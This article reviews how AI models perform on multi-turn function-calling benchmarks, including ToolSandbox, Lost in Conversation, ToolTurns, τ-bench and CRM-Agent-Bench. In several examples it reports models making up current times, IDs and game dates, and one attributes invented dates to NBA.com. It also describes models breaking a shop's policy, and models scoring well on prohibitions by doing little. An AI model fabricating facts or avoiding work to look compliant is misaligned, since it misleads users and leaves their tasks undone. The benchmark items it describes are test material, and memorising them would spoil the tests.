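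To investigate the failures, Hwang and colleagues told three smaller models the correct next function at every step. The models still succeeded in only 64% to 68% of scenarios, and choosing the wrong function caused just 4% of the remaining failures. They gave up without making a necessary call, made calls too early or filled in the wrong arguments. BFCL's "multiple" items ask a model to pick the right function from several, which is the decision the researchers had made for the models.

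In the newest results, *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol tool tasks from BFCL and ToolSandbox and let it choose each action from a menu. It scored 99% on the easy tasks, 88% on the medium ones and 66% on the hard ones. It fell well short on the hard tasks even though choosing from a menu is probably easier than writing calls from scratch. Because of that difference, these figures are not comparable with ordinary ToolSandbox scores.

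### Recognising that a function is missing

Some ToolSandbox scenarios are impossible because Lu and colleagues removed a function that the model needs. In one, the model can calculate the difference between two times but cannot look up the current time. GPT-4 made up a current time and did the calculation anyway, which triggered a minefield (an event that the scenario forbids). The model would have had no reason to invent anything if the request had been complete and every function available.

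GPT-4o had the highest overall score in the original study but scored only 42.0 on these scenarios. Mistral-7B, one of the weakest models overall, scored 76.8. Lu and colleagues call this a side effect of its poor tool use, because a model that rarely makes a proper call also rarely makes a forbidden one. BFCL's irrelevance items have the same flaw, since a model can score well on them by rarely making a proper call.

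Advice that helps a model in one scenario can hurt it in another. Hwang and colleagues found that telling models not to give up before trying the available functions raised the success rate of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 57.9% to 64.5% across their ToolSandbox scenarios. But when a needed function is missing, the model should give up.

A model's general ability is also a poor predictor of whether it will notice that something is missing. Li and colleagues tested 18 fast models that choose from a list of options, and removed the correct option from some questions. The models' ability to detect the missing option ranged from near chance to fairly good, and was only loosely related to their overall performance.

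### How much a single-turn test could include

Single-turn tests can cover missing details and missing functions. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) is a single-turn test of both, adapted from BFCL's user-contributed items. It keeps some requests unchanged, removes a required detail from others, and turns others into related requests that the function can't handle. The model must choose between making a call, asking a follow-up question, saying that it can't help and answering without a function. Answering without a function is always wrong, because every question needs information or abilities that the model doesn't have.

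Unlike BFCL's irrelevance items, When2Call also tests what a model does instead of making a call. Its impossible requests are harder to spot because they are closely related to the available functions. Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on similar examples, and its accuracy on When2Call rose from 49.1% to 70.0%. Its score on BFCL's user-contributed calls barely changed, from 62.2% to 62.5%. Two versions of a model that write calls about equally well can therefore differ widely in how well they decide when to make one.

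In 2026, Laskar and colleagues ran a spoken version of When2Call, on which OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored highest, at 71.9%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the best score on CONFETTI's calls but did not score highest on this test, so a company that cares about both skills would need both tests.

It is less clear how well single-turn items of this kind predict performance in conversation. HammerBench includes single-turn requests that no available function can handle, and conversations in which the user suddenly switches tasks. The ten models' rankings on the two have a correlation of about 0.77, but their scores on the single-turn requests varied widely, from 3.9% to 89.7%.

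*Close the Loop* reports similar scores for two leading models on BFCL's irrelevance items, 79.4% for GPT-5.2 and 77.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. On multi-turn tasks, withholding a function lowered Gemini's score from 69.0% to 63.0% but roughly halved GPT-5.2's, from 36.5% to 18.0%. A developer could not have predicted that difference from the irrelevance scores.

A benchmark needs some earlier conversation to test corrections and references properly, but that conversation doesn't have to be live. CONFETTI supplies a finished transcript and grades only the next reply, so the model's earlier behaviour can't affect the result. However, Alkhouli and colleagues warn that a model may imitate the correct turns in the transcript, which would inflate its scores later in a conversation.

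The model also never has to deal with its own mistakes. On its own, it might have booked a room in Salzburg after the first message, but in the transcript the assistant sensibly asked for the date. A test of whether the model would notice and cancel the unwanted room needs a booking system that records the model's calls and a user who responds to them.

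## How far do scores fall when the same task is spread over several turns?

Most gaps between single-turn and multi-turn scores come from comparing different tasks. In *ToolTurns*, models score 2 to 16 points higher on opening requests than on second follow-ups, but the follow-ups are different requests, and Gholami and colleagues caution that the pattern doesn't isolate how much the conversation itself lowers scores. To isolate that effect, a test has to give models the same task both in one message and spread over several.

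In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including function calling, with each task spread over several turns. They first posted the paper in May 2025, and ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, named it one of its outstanding papers.

### Cutting up an instruction

Laban and colleagues split each of about 600 instructions from existing single-turn benchmarks into pieces, which they call shards. For function calling, they used 105 of BFCL's parallel items, in which one request needs several calls. One such request is for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. The sharded version has five messages, in which the user asks for a 35-minute playlist, then for Taylor Swift, then for some Maroon 5 as well, then sets 20 minutes for Taylor Swift, and finally gives the remaining 15 to Maroon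 5.

The first piece always states the general aim, and each later piece adds one detail. A language model proposed the cuts, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. They then ran every instruction in three ways:

- **Complete:** the model gets the original instruction in one message.
- **All pieces at once:** the model gets the pieces as a bulleted list in one message.
- **Turn by turn:** a simulated user (GPT-4o-mini) reveals at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fits the conversation, for instance to answer a question from the model.

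The list is a control. Splitting an instruction changes its wording and could lose information. If that caused the drop, scores would fall on the list too.

Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Nobody told the models that more details would follow. The grader scored every answer, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or no pieces of the instruction were left. Only the best answer counted, so a model had several chances in a conversation but only one when it received the complete instruction. Wrong calls had no consequences because no function ran.

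### The fall, task by task

Averaging the published scores over the models gives these results:

| Task | Complete | All pieces at once | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| Python code | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Maths problems | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

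Across all six tasks in the paper, the average score falls from about 66 to 39 when the task is spread over several turns. Across the four pass/fail tasks (the first four rows), it falls from about 84 to 49. Neither result matches the average fall from 90% to 65% that the paper's introduction describes and people often repeat. The paper's other headline figure, an average loss of 39%, does match its results. That figure is the average of the percentage of its single-turn score that each model loses on each task.

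On function calls, the average drops by 39 points. The rewording explains almost none of this, since models did about as well with the list as with the original instruction. Individual models differ enormously:

| Model | Complete | All pieces at once | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.5 | 98.4 | 72.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98.0 | 98.3 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
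| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0 | 97.0 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 83.0 | 45.5 |

Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the strongest models in the study, score lower than Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest, when the function-calling task is spread over several turns. When the Python coding task is spread over several turns, both score more than 40 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B.

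The grading may be partly responsible. The reference answer for a parallel item contains all the calls together. Suppose a model writes the call for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift as soon as it has the details, and later writes only the call for Maroon 5. In a real music app, the user would get both artists because the first call would already have run. In this test, the model would fail because no single answer would contain both calls. A model that responds to the last detail by asking "Shall I go ahead?" can also fail, because the simulated user has nothing left to reveal and the conversation ends. If some models do either of these things more than others, that would help explain the strange order, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell how often it happened.

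Other features of the test make it easier than real use, since the simulated user never changes their mind and always supplies every detail eventually, and the model gets repeated attempts. Laban and colleagues therefore think their results probably understate the problem. For function calls, it seems safe to conclude that spreading a request over several turns lowers scores, but 39 points is an unreliable estimate of the drop.

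The fall also depends on how the pieces of the task relate to one another. When Laban and colleagues had two models translate a ten-sentence document that arrived two sentences at a time, scores didn't fall. The models could translate each new pair without revising what they had already done. By the same logic, a user who books Vienna in one message and Salzburg in the next shouldn't cause much trouble, but one who spreads the details of a single booking over both messages might.

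### Less able, or less consistent?

A model can score 60% by completing six of ten instructions on every attempt and never completing the other four, or by completing nine of the ten on about two attempts in three. In the second case, the model can complete nearly every instruction, but none of them reliably.

Laban and colleagues compared the scores from ten runs of each instruction. They call the 90th-percentile score the model's *aptitude*, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles its *unreliability*. Moving from complete instructions to turn-by-turn conversations lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of a conversation based on the same instruction were about 50 points apart, so one successful demonstration of a booking assistant is weak evidence that the same conversation will succeed next time.

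The small loss of aptitude shows only that models can still complete most of these tasks some of the time. On a pass/fail task, an instruction earns full marks for aptitude if at least two of its ten runs succeed, so a model could drop from ten successes to three without losing any aptitude. That drop would matter to a customer who makes one booking, because the booking would be much more likely to fail.

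Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, improves reliability much less in conversation. With complete instructions, lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In turn-by-turn conversations, unreliability was still 29.7 points with both the model and the simulated user at 0. Laban and colleagues explain that a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

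Splitting an instruction across just two messages made GPT-4o much less consistent. The researchers cut each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. The gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs was 19 points with the complete instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. These instructions were more complicated than most in the study, so a single split may have less effect on simpler requests.

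The most plausible cause is that models answer too soon. In one conversation, the user asks for the total calories in Andrew's pastries without saying what the pastries are. Llama 3.1 8B invents four kinds, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and keeps adjusting its figures for them as the user gives the real details. Its final answer leaves out half of the pastries the user described.

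On the code and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. Some of that difference may arise because missing information is easier to notice in some problems than in others. Laban and colleagues couldn't repeat the analysis for function calls, because models nearly always attempted a call after the first message. That is consistent with HammerBench and ToolSandbox, where other researchers found that models invented ID numbers and current times.

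### Reminding the model what the user said

If models lose track of details, an application could repeat them. Laban and colleagues tried two ways to do this on the four pass/fail tasks. In one, each new user message also repeated all the earlier ones. In the other, the conversation ran as usual, then a final message told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, listed every piece again and asked for another attempt.

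| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces at once | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Turn by turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Turn by turn, repeating earlier messages | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Turn by turn, with a final list | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Repeating earlier messages recovered 18% of the loss for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. The final list recovered about half, but it isn't a realistic remedy because an application can't determine which message will be the last or whether the model's answers so far are wrong.

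The final list gives GPT-4o the same information as the all-at-once condition, yet the model scores 14 points lower, even though it has already had several chances to get the answer right. Forgetting can't explain the gap, because the latest message contains every detail. Something earlier in the conversation, probably the model's own wrong answers, still leads it to make mistakes.

Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask for a summary of everything they have said and take it to a new conversation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) automates a similar idea, using a separate component to rewrite the user's messages as an explicit instruction before the assistant acts on them. The paper reports that this significantly reduces the loss. However, starting a new conversation doesn't undo tool calls. If the assistant has already booked a room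 in Salzburg, the new conversation has to take that booking into account.

Laban and colleagues tried warning GPT-4o in the prompt that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score across the four tasks rose by only about one point, and its function-calling score fell from 65.0 to 59.0.

### Newer models and retrained ones

The original study tested models from 2025 or earlier. In early 2026, Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. The biggest improvement was on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

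The improvement may be smaller than those figures suggest. The original 39% loss is relative to scores with the complete instruction, but The Decoder describes the new test as a comparison with the list of pieces. Relative to the list, the original loss would have been about 36%. The article gives no separate result for function calls.

*TurnWise* (2026), which compares models' replies in ordinary chat, also finds that GPT-5 Chat does worse in multi-turn conversations than its single-turn ability would suggest.

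A larger study from September 2026 found a much smaller fall on a different task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 factual questions into pieces and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models. At each turn, a search system looked for relevant documents and passed them to the model. When the search used everything the user had said so far, scores fell by an average of 5.1 points, or 11.7%.

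The control, in which the pieces came as a list, shows that most of the loss came from rewording the question rather than from conversation. Averaged over the seven search methods, scores were 5.8 points lower with the list than with the complete question, because the new wording made some searches worse. Spreading the pieces over several turns then slightly raised the average, since each message triggered another search and gave the model another chance to answer. Without any search system, the average fell by 4.0 points, of which only 1.5 came from spreading the pieces over turns. Comparing only complete questions with conversations would have made the whole loss look like an effect of conversation.

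These results don't show that the problem has shrunk to a third of its former size, because the ten models include old ones such as GPT-4o-mini, and a short factual answer gives a model less to assemble than several function calls do. Newer models still vary in how many points they lose. OpenAI's 5.6 Luna scored highest both with complete questions and in conversation but lost 5.4 points between them, while Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7. Gemma's answers still became less consistent in conversation, with nearly twice as much variation between runs.

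In the best follow-up on function calls, *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) reran the original test on five small open-weight models (3 to 14 billion parameters), then trained them to do better. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.6% when given all the pieces of a task at once and 45.0% when given them turn by turn, close to the 83.0% and 45.5% that Laban and colleagues found.

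The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example conversations to wait, or to ask for what is missing, until it has enough information to answer. The second stage uses two copies of the same model. One copy gets all the pieces in a single message, and the other gets them in a conversation that includes its own earlier replies. Training pushes the second copy to give the same final answer as the first. This doesn't require a stronger model to supply the answers, because the model can already handle the complete request.

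Chen and colleagues trained the models on maths problems this way and then gave them a short round of 45 to 67 function-calling examples. Turn-by-turn function-calling scores rose sharply:

| Model | All pieces at once, before training | Turn by turn, before | Turn by turn, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.1 | 37.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6 | 45.0 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.2 | 42.4 | 85.0 |
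| OLMo 2 13B | 62.0 | 27.9 | 65.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 67.3 | 29.9 | 89.0 |

After training, two of the models did better in conversation than they had with the whole task in one message. Chen and colleagues attribute this to format. The checker requires a strict call format, which the two models often got wrong even when the content was right, and they learned it from the short round of training examples. Learning the format could also explain some of the improvement in the other models. But Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had little trouble with the format in a single message, so most of their loss must have come from how they behaved in conversation, and training removed most of it.

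*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) also narrowed the gap, by rewarding a model both for correct answers and for holding back when it can't yet answer. The paper's main measure of performance in conversation rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate of appropriate holding back from 33.5% to 73.4%. The fall in scores looks more like a habit that ordinary training leaves in place than a fixed limit on what models can do. If developers have begun training their largest models in similar ways, scores from 2025 will be a poor guide to current products.

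### A Korean test that points the other way

*FunctionChat-Bench* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models in Korean on 500 single calls and 45 dialogues. Each model writes 200 turns across the dialogues. In 70 of these it should make a call, in 71 report a result, in 36 ask for a missing detail, and in 23 respond to small talk or a request that no function can handle. GPT-4 judged the answers, and a person corrected its mistakes.

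| Model | Single calls | Calls in dialogues | Questions about missing details | All dialogue turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.4% | 97% | 58% | 84% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.6% | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 94% | 86% | 94% |
| Solar Mini | 83.6% | 63% | 8% | 53% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 64.4% | 69% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.2% | 70% | 83% | 82% |
| Functionary Medium | 57.0% | 56% | 69% | 73% |
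| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.0% | 66% | 89% | 81% |

Six of the eight models wrote calls more accurately in dialogues than for single requests. Only Solar Mini got much worse, and it also almost never asked for missing details.

This doesn't contradict the results of Laban and colleagues, because Lee and colleagues used different requests in the dialogues than in the single-call set. The single-call set is also deliberately difficult, since many of its items offer several functions that closely resemble the right one. And in the dialogues, as in CONFETTI, the model continues from a supplied history instead of its own earlier replies. The dialogues contain only 70 calls, so each one moves a score by 1.4 points, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

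The test is more useful for comparing skills within a dialogue. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best of the eight at writing calls, both alone and in dialogues, but it asked for missing details only 58% of the time. Someone choosing a model from the first column would pick it over GPT-4 Turbo, which handled the dialogues better overall.

### Does the single-turn ranking carry over?

In the scores that Laban and colleagues published, models that do best with complete instructions also tend to do best turn by turn, but the strength of this relationship varies by task. The rank correlation between the two settings, calculated from those scores, is 0.95 for Python code, 0.69 for database queries, 0.68 for maths and 0.54 for function calls, the lowest of the four pass/fail tasks.

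Part of the reason is that the single-turn function-calling scores are close together. Nine of the 15 models scored between 94.1% and 98.5% on complete instructions, so small differences decide their order. When the instructions came turn by turn, the same nine scored between 33.3% and 72.0%. Without the four weakest models, which few companies would consider, the correlation between single-turn and multi-turn scores drops to 0.32. With only 11 models, that is hard to distinguish from no relationship. On Python code, single-turn scores ranged from 18.8% to 99.4%, which made it much easier to tell good models from bad ones.

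In the Korean test, single-call scores have a rank correlation of 0.79 with scores for calls in dialogues, but only 0.55 with scores across all dialogue turns. Both figures are based on only eight models. In Handa and Azad's results, the top model stayed first, but Llama 3.3 70B went from 5.1 points ahead of Gemma-4-31B to about level with it.

In *ToolTurns*, Gholami and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between scores on single requests and scores on whole conversations made up of those same requests. Both scores already included the effects of conversation, so the correlation doesn't show how well single-turn benchmarks predict performance in conversation. A ranking based on complete, single-turn instructions seems to separate weak models from strong ones fairly well. It is much less useful for choosing among models that all score above 90%, which is usually the choice a buyer faces.

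## How well do current models complete whole conversations with tools?

When researchers split an instruction into pieces, the pieces stay the same whatever the model replies, but real users react to the replies. If an assistant gives someone the wrong date for a concert, their next question may be about parking on that date. Some benchmarks reproduce this by having a language model play the user and respond to each reply. The best published scores on four such tests are about 40%, 51%, 84% and 99%, so readers need to know what a test involves to interpret its score.

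### Three requests in a row

*ToolTurns*, which Gholami and colleagues released in November 2026, covers an unusually wide range of functions. Its 2,620 problems draw on 1,827 tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs. The tools have 11,004 endpoints in total, which are single operations such as listing a team's games. Each problem makes only some of them available, 26.5 on average.

For each problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote a vague opening request and a few details that the request leaves out. The model under test can call functions, ask the user a question or give a final answer. If it asks, the simulated user works the relevant details into a reply. After the final answer, the simulated user makes a follow-up request that builds on the conversation, and later a second one. The simulated user sees the messages but not the function calls. A model judge then decides whether the answer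 to each of the three requests fully met the user's need.

No call reaches a live service. The functions return saved responses where these exist, and otherwise a language model makes up a response.

In problem 2610, the user has heard about "a big game coming up soon" and asks when it is. The withheld details are the league (NBA), city (Los Angeles), team (Lakers) and month (October). The model has 48 endpoints for basketball data, web searches and geography, but calls for basketball data return an error message, games from past seasons or another team's games.

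Gemma 4 31B replied with a question about which sport or game the user meant. The basketball data was about the Milwaukee Bucks, and Gemma did not use it. It searched the web instead and gave a Lakers game against the Boston Celtics on 31 October 2024 as its answer. The judge passed this answer and both follow-ups, but checked the dates only against the search results, not the real schedule.

GPT-4o-mini treated the request as being about basketball without clarifying, found a news snippet about a playoff game in July and presented that as the answer. The user corrected it and supplied the missing details, but the model still couldn't find the date. It resolved one of the three requests.

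OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b asked a good question and then invented dates for three home games, which it attributed to NBA.com. The simulated user, who had no way of knowing the dates were invented, then asked when one of the games started and, after that, about vegetarian food at its fan festival. The model failed all three requests. A test that supplies a finished transcript, as CONFETTI does, can't produce this kind of failure.

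Claude Opus 4.8 asked for the sport, team and dates. It found a season opener on 5 October 2026 and admitted that it couldn't confirm the starting time. Since the user had asked for the exact date and time, the judge failed the answer, just as it had failed the invented schedule. Opus resolved only one request in this conversation, although it has the best results over the whole benchmark:

| Model | Opening request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All three |
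|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7% | 63.9% | 62.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.6% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 25.1% |
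| gpt-oss-120b | 65.2% | 51.5% | 49.0% | 24.9% |

For all nine models, the share of conversations completed is six to eight percentage points higher than it would be if successes on the three requests were independent. Problems like the basketball one, where every model has to work with bad data, would produce this pattern by concentrating failures in the same conversations.

All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the opening request, and most of the drop came at the first follow-up. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the conversation itself, partly because the judge doesn't see the results of function calls for earlier requests. In one conversation, Gemma 4 correctly reported the balance of a user's cryptocurrency wallet. The user then asked for a breakdown of the assets, the function returned an empty list, and Gemma repeated the earlier figures. The judge marked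 them as fabricated, although they came from the earlier function call. The answer may still have been inadequate, since Gemma didn't resolve the conflict between the two results.

The judge's explanations describe content as unsupported in 16.5% of failed follow-ups and 7.3% of failed opening requests. Models may invent more as a conversation goes on, or the judge may more often lack the evidence it needs. Gholami and colleagues haven't established how much the missing evidence lowers the follow-up scores.

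The largest drop, 16 points for gpt-oss-120b, also has a technical cause. In 56% of its conversations, the model wrote an answer as ordinary text instead of calling the function that closes a request. The request then stayed open, the user kept talking, and the judge graded the last answer.

A model can score well on dialogue quality while doing very little, and these scores barely track success. In one conversation, the user wants to know about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the list of phone brands stops at Lenovo, so no model can look up Samsung as intended. GPT-5.4-mini gave up on all three of the user's requests and scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality. Opus told the user that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. It resolved all three requests but scored 0.60, partly because its answer went beyond what the functions had returned.

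The weaker models gave up more often. The three most successful models each gave up in at most 1.1% of their final answers, while GPT-5.4-mini did so in 6.9% and gpt-oss-120b in 12.4%. GPT-5.4-mini also handled 28% of opening requests without looking anything up, and resolved fewer than half of those.

### Customers, company rules and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller and more tightly controlled test of customer service from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The original version has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The model gets functions that read and change the shop's or airline's database, and a written policy it must follow. A simulated customer has private instructions describing who they are and what they want.

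In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Under the shop's policy, she can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so she can't do both. Her instructions are to choose whichever saves more money, and to ask how much she would save either way. The model should find that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, explain this and process the return.

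The grader checks that the final database is identical to the one the correct return would produce and that both amounts appear in the model's replies, so the model can look things up in any order and phrase its questions as it likes. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one outcome is possible under the policy. They acknowledge that a model can still break the rules and pass. For example, if it returns the bottle without first getting Mei's confirmation, it violates the policy, but the final database is the same.

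In 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its failures in the shop. In about 55%, it filled in a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 25%, it made the wrong decision, often by breaking a rule. One customer wanted to exchange two items, and the policy requires collecting all the items first because the exchange function works only once per order. GPT-4o exchanged one item immediately and could no longer exchange the other. Each argument in that call may have been correct, in which case a single-turn grader would have passed it.

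In the remaining failures, GPT-4o completed only part of the request. For example, it might check only one order when a customer had the wrong address on several.

The researchers removed the written policy to see how much it mattered. GPT-4o's score fell by only 4.4 points in the shop but by 22.4 points at the airline, where baggage allowances depend on membership tier and cabin class. Most of its successes in the shop therefore seem to have come from common sense about how shops work, which a company with unusual rules can't rely on.

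### When the customer has to do some of the work

Phone company customers often have to change settings on their own phones. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain with 114 tasks in which the simulated customer can also call functions. The customer might complain that mobile data doesn't work. The model can turn on roaming for the customer's line, but it can't see whether the phone is in airplane mode, so it has to ask the customer to check and to turn it off if it's on. The task succeeds if the phone's final state meets conditions such as having a connection.

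With a customer involved, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 49% of these tasks, o4-mini on 42% and GPT-4.1 on 34%. Barres and colleagues then ran the same tasks without a customer, giving the model a written summary of the problem and control of every function, including those on the phone. GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25.

This comes much closer to measuring the effect of conversation than the drop on ToolTurns' follow-ups does, because the underlying problems are the same. But it also includes the effect of giving the model direct control of the phone when there is no customer. GPT-4.1 failed about 66% of the tasks with a customer and nearly half without one, so the customer accounted for only a minority of the failures. Both models also did worse on problems that needed more actions, with or without a customer.

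By 2026, the telecom tasks were too easy to show which of the leading models was better. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a compilation of published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. If Opus 4.6's score is accurate, it could gain at most 0.7 points from working without a customer to guide. The large loss that Barres and colleagues measured in 2025 has almost disappeared for that model on these tasks.

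That is real progress, but it may not carry over fully to other phone companies. The tasks and the program that generates them have been public since 2025, so developers could have trained models on similar problems. Scores can also depend heavily on which model plays the customer. Wizwand's *Agentic Task on tau2 Telecom* lists HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, a Korean model, at 92.3% with GPT-5.1 as the customer and 65.1% with GPT-4.1. GPT-5.1's own score hardly changed with the same switch, from 81.2% to 80.9%.

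Scores on these benchmarks can also change for reasons unrelated to the model or the customer. In December 2025, Princeton HAL withdrew one set of results from its independent leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, because the software around the models had included examples from the test. In 2026, Sierra corrected wrong reference actions and ambiguous instructions in the shop, airline and telecom tasks, so older scores aren't strictly comparable with newer ones.

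### Rules the model has to find

Sierra released a third version of the benchmark on 18 March 2026. Its new banking domain doesn't give the model the rules. According to *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the model has to search 698 documents, and some of the functions it needs are not on its initial list, so it learns of them only by reading the right document. The domain has 97 tasks, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), and the grader checks the final database, as in the earlier domains.

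A customer who disputes a card payment might need the model to find the dispute policy across several documents, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. At launch, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reported that the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. When the researchers gave models exactly the documents they needed, the best success rate was only about 40%. Search was therefore part of the problem, but even models given the right documents usually failed to work out what to do or to carry it out.

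Scores have risen quickly since launch. A later update from Sierra put the best result at about 37%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These scores are double the launch score, but the models still fail about half of the tasks.

Spoken conversations are harder for models than typed ones. Sierra's voice test uses the same tasks, functions and grader as the text version, but a caller may interrupt, call from a noisy place or lose part of a sentence on a bad line. If the model mishears a letter in a name or an email address, it can't verify the caller, and the rest of the task fails. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best voice model scored 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, while the best text models with reasoning scored about 85%. A company that relied on the text score would overestimate how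 well its assistant handles phone calls.

*τ^τ-Bench* (2026), the newest benchmark in the family, is further from ordinary function calling than the earlier ones. It has a model build a customer-service agent, then scores that agent on its conversations.

### Business tasks with every check required

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at Salesforce, covers the most recent models. It tests sixteen systems on 555 tasks from nine areas of business, including retail, travel, payments and customer support. A simulated user responds to the model's messages, and each task starts with a fresh copy of the company's records.

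Each task has its own checks, which may cover the tool calls, their arguments and order, the reply to the user, the final records, and anything the model must not do or change. A task counts as a success only if all its checks pass.

In one example, a model had to process a $15.50 purchase. It made the right call, in the right order, and told the customer what they needed to know. But it processed the purchase twice, so the customer's loyalty balance rose to 310 points instead of 155, an error detected only by the check on the final records.

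Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with 83.6%, and GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B tied for last at 64.3%. The top eight systems scored within 2.9 points of one another, and systems with similar scores swapped ranks in repeated runs. Claude Opus 5 came second but cost $191 to run on all the tasks, compared with $16 for Gemini. The sixteen systems tested don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which led Artificial Analysis' overall index in September 2026, so the best score may already be out of date.

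The average also doesn't show how much success rates differed between areas. Across the sixteen systems, the mean success rate was 90% for onboarding but 56% for customer support, the largest area, with 125 tasks. Every system did worse on customer support than overall. Muse Glimmer 30B did best on customer support, with 68%, but ranked twelfth on the whole benchmark, so a company picking a support assistant from the overall ranking would probably not have chosen it.

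A satisfactory reply was weak evidence that the model had completed the task. On the 402 tasks that include a check on the reply, the reply passed but the task failed in 650 of the sixteen systems' runs, or about one in ten. For every system, the most common type of failure was a mismatch between the tool calls it made and the ones the task required.

Prohibitions made tasks harder, but mostly not because models violated them. Systems succeeded in 66.8% of runs on the 165 tasks that forbid something, compared with 82.1% on the tasks without prohibitions. Yet they respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs on the restricted tasks, and nearly three-quarters of the failures on those tasks involved no violation. In those failures, the model didn't complete the permitted part of the job or didn't do it properly. As with BFCL's irrelevance items, a model can avoid forbidden actions by doing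 little, so a high compliance rate is reassuring only if the model also finishes its work.

### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Main difficulty | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolTurns | Many unfamiliar functions, some with bad data | A model judge accepts all three answers | 39.8% |
| τ-bench banking | Finding rules and functions in 698 documents | The final database is correct | 51.3% |
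| CRM-Agent-Bench | Varied business procedures | Every check for the task passes | 83.6% |
| τ²-bench telecom | Getting the customer to fix their own phone | The phone ends up in the right state | 99.3% |

The banking and telecom tests come from the same company, and both use a simulated customer and check the final state. Their best scores, from different models, are 48 points apart. Both tests involve conversation, so it can't explain most of that difference. The telecom policy explains how to diagnose a faulty phone, often step by step, while in banking the model has to find the procedure first and then apply it correctly.

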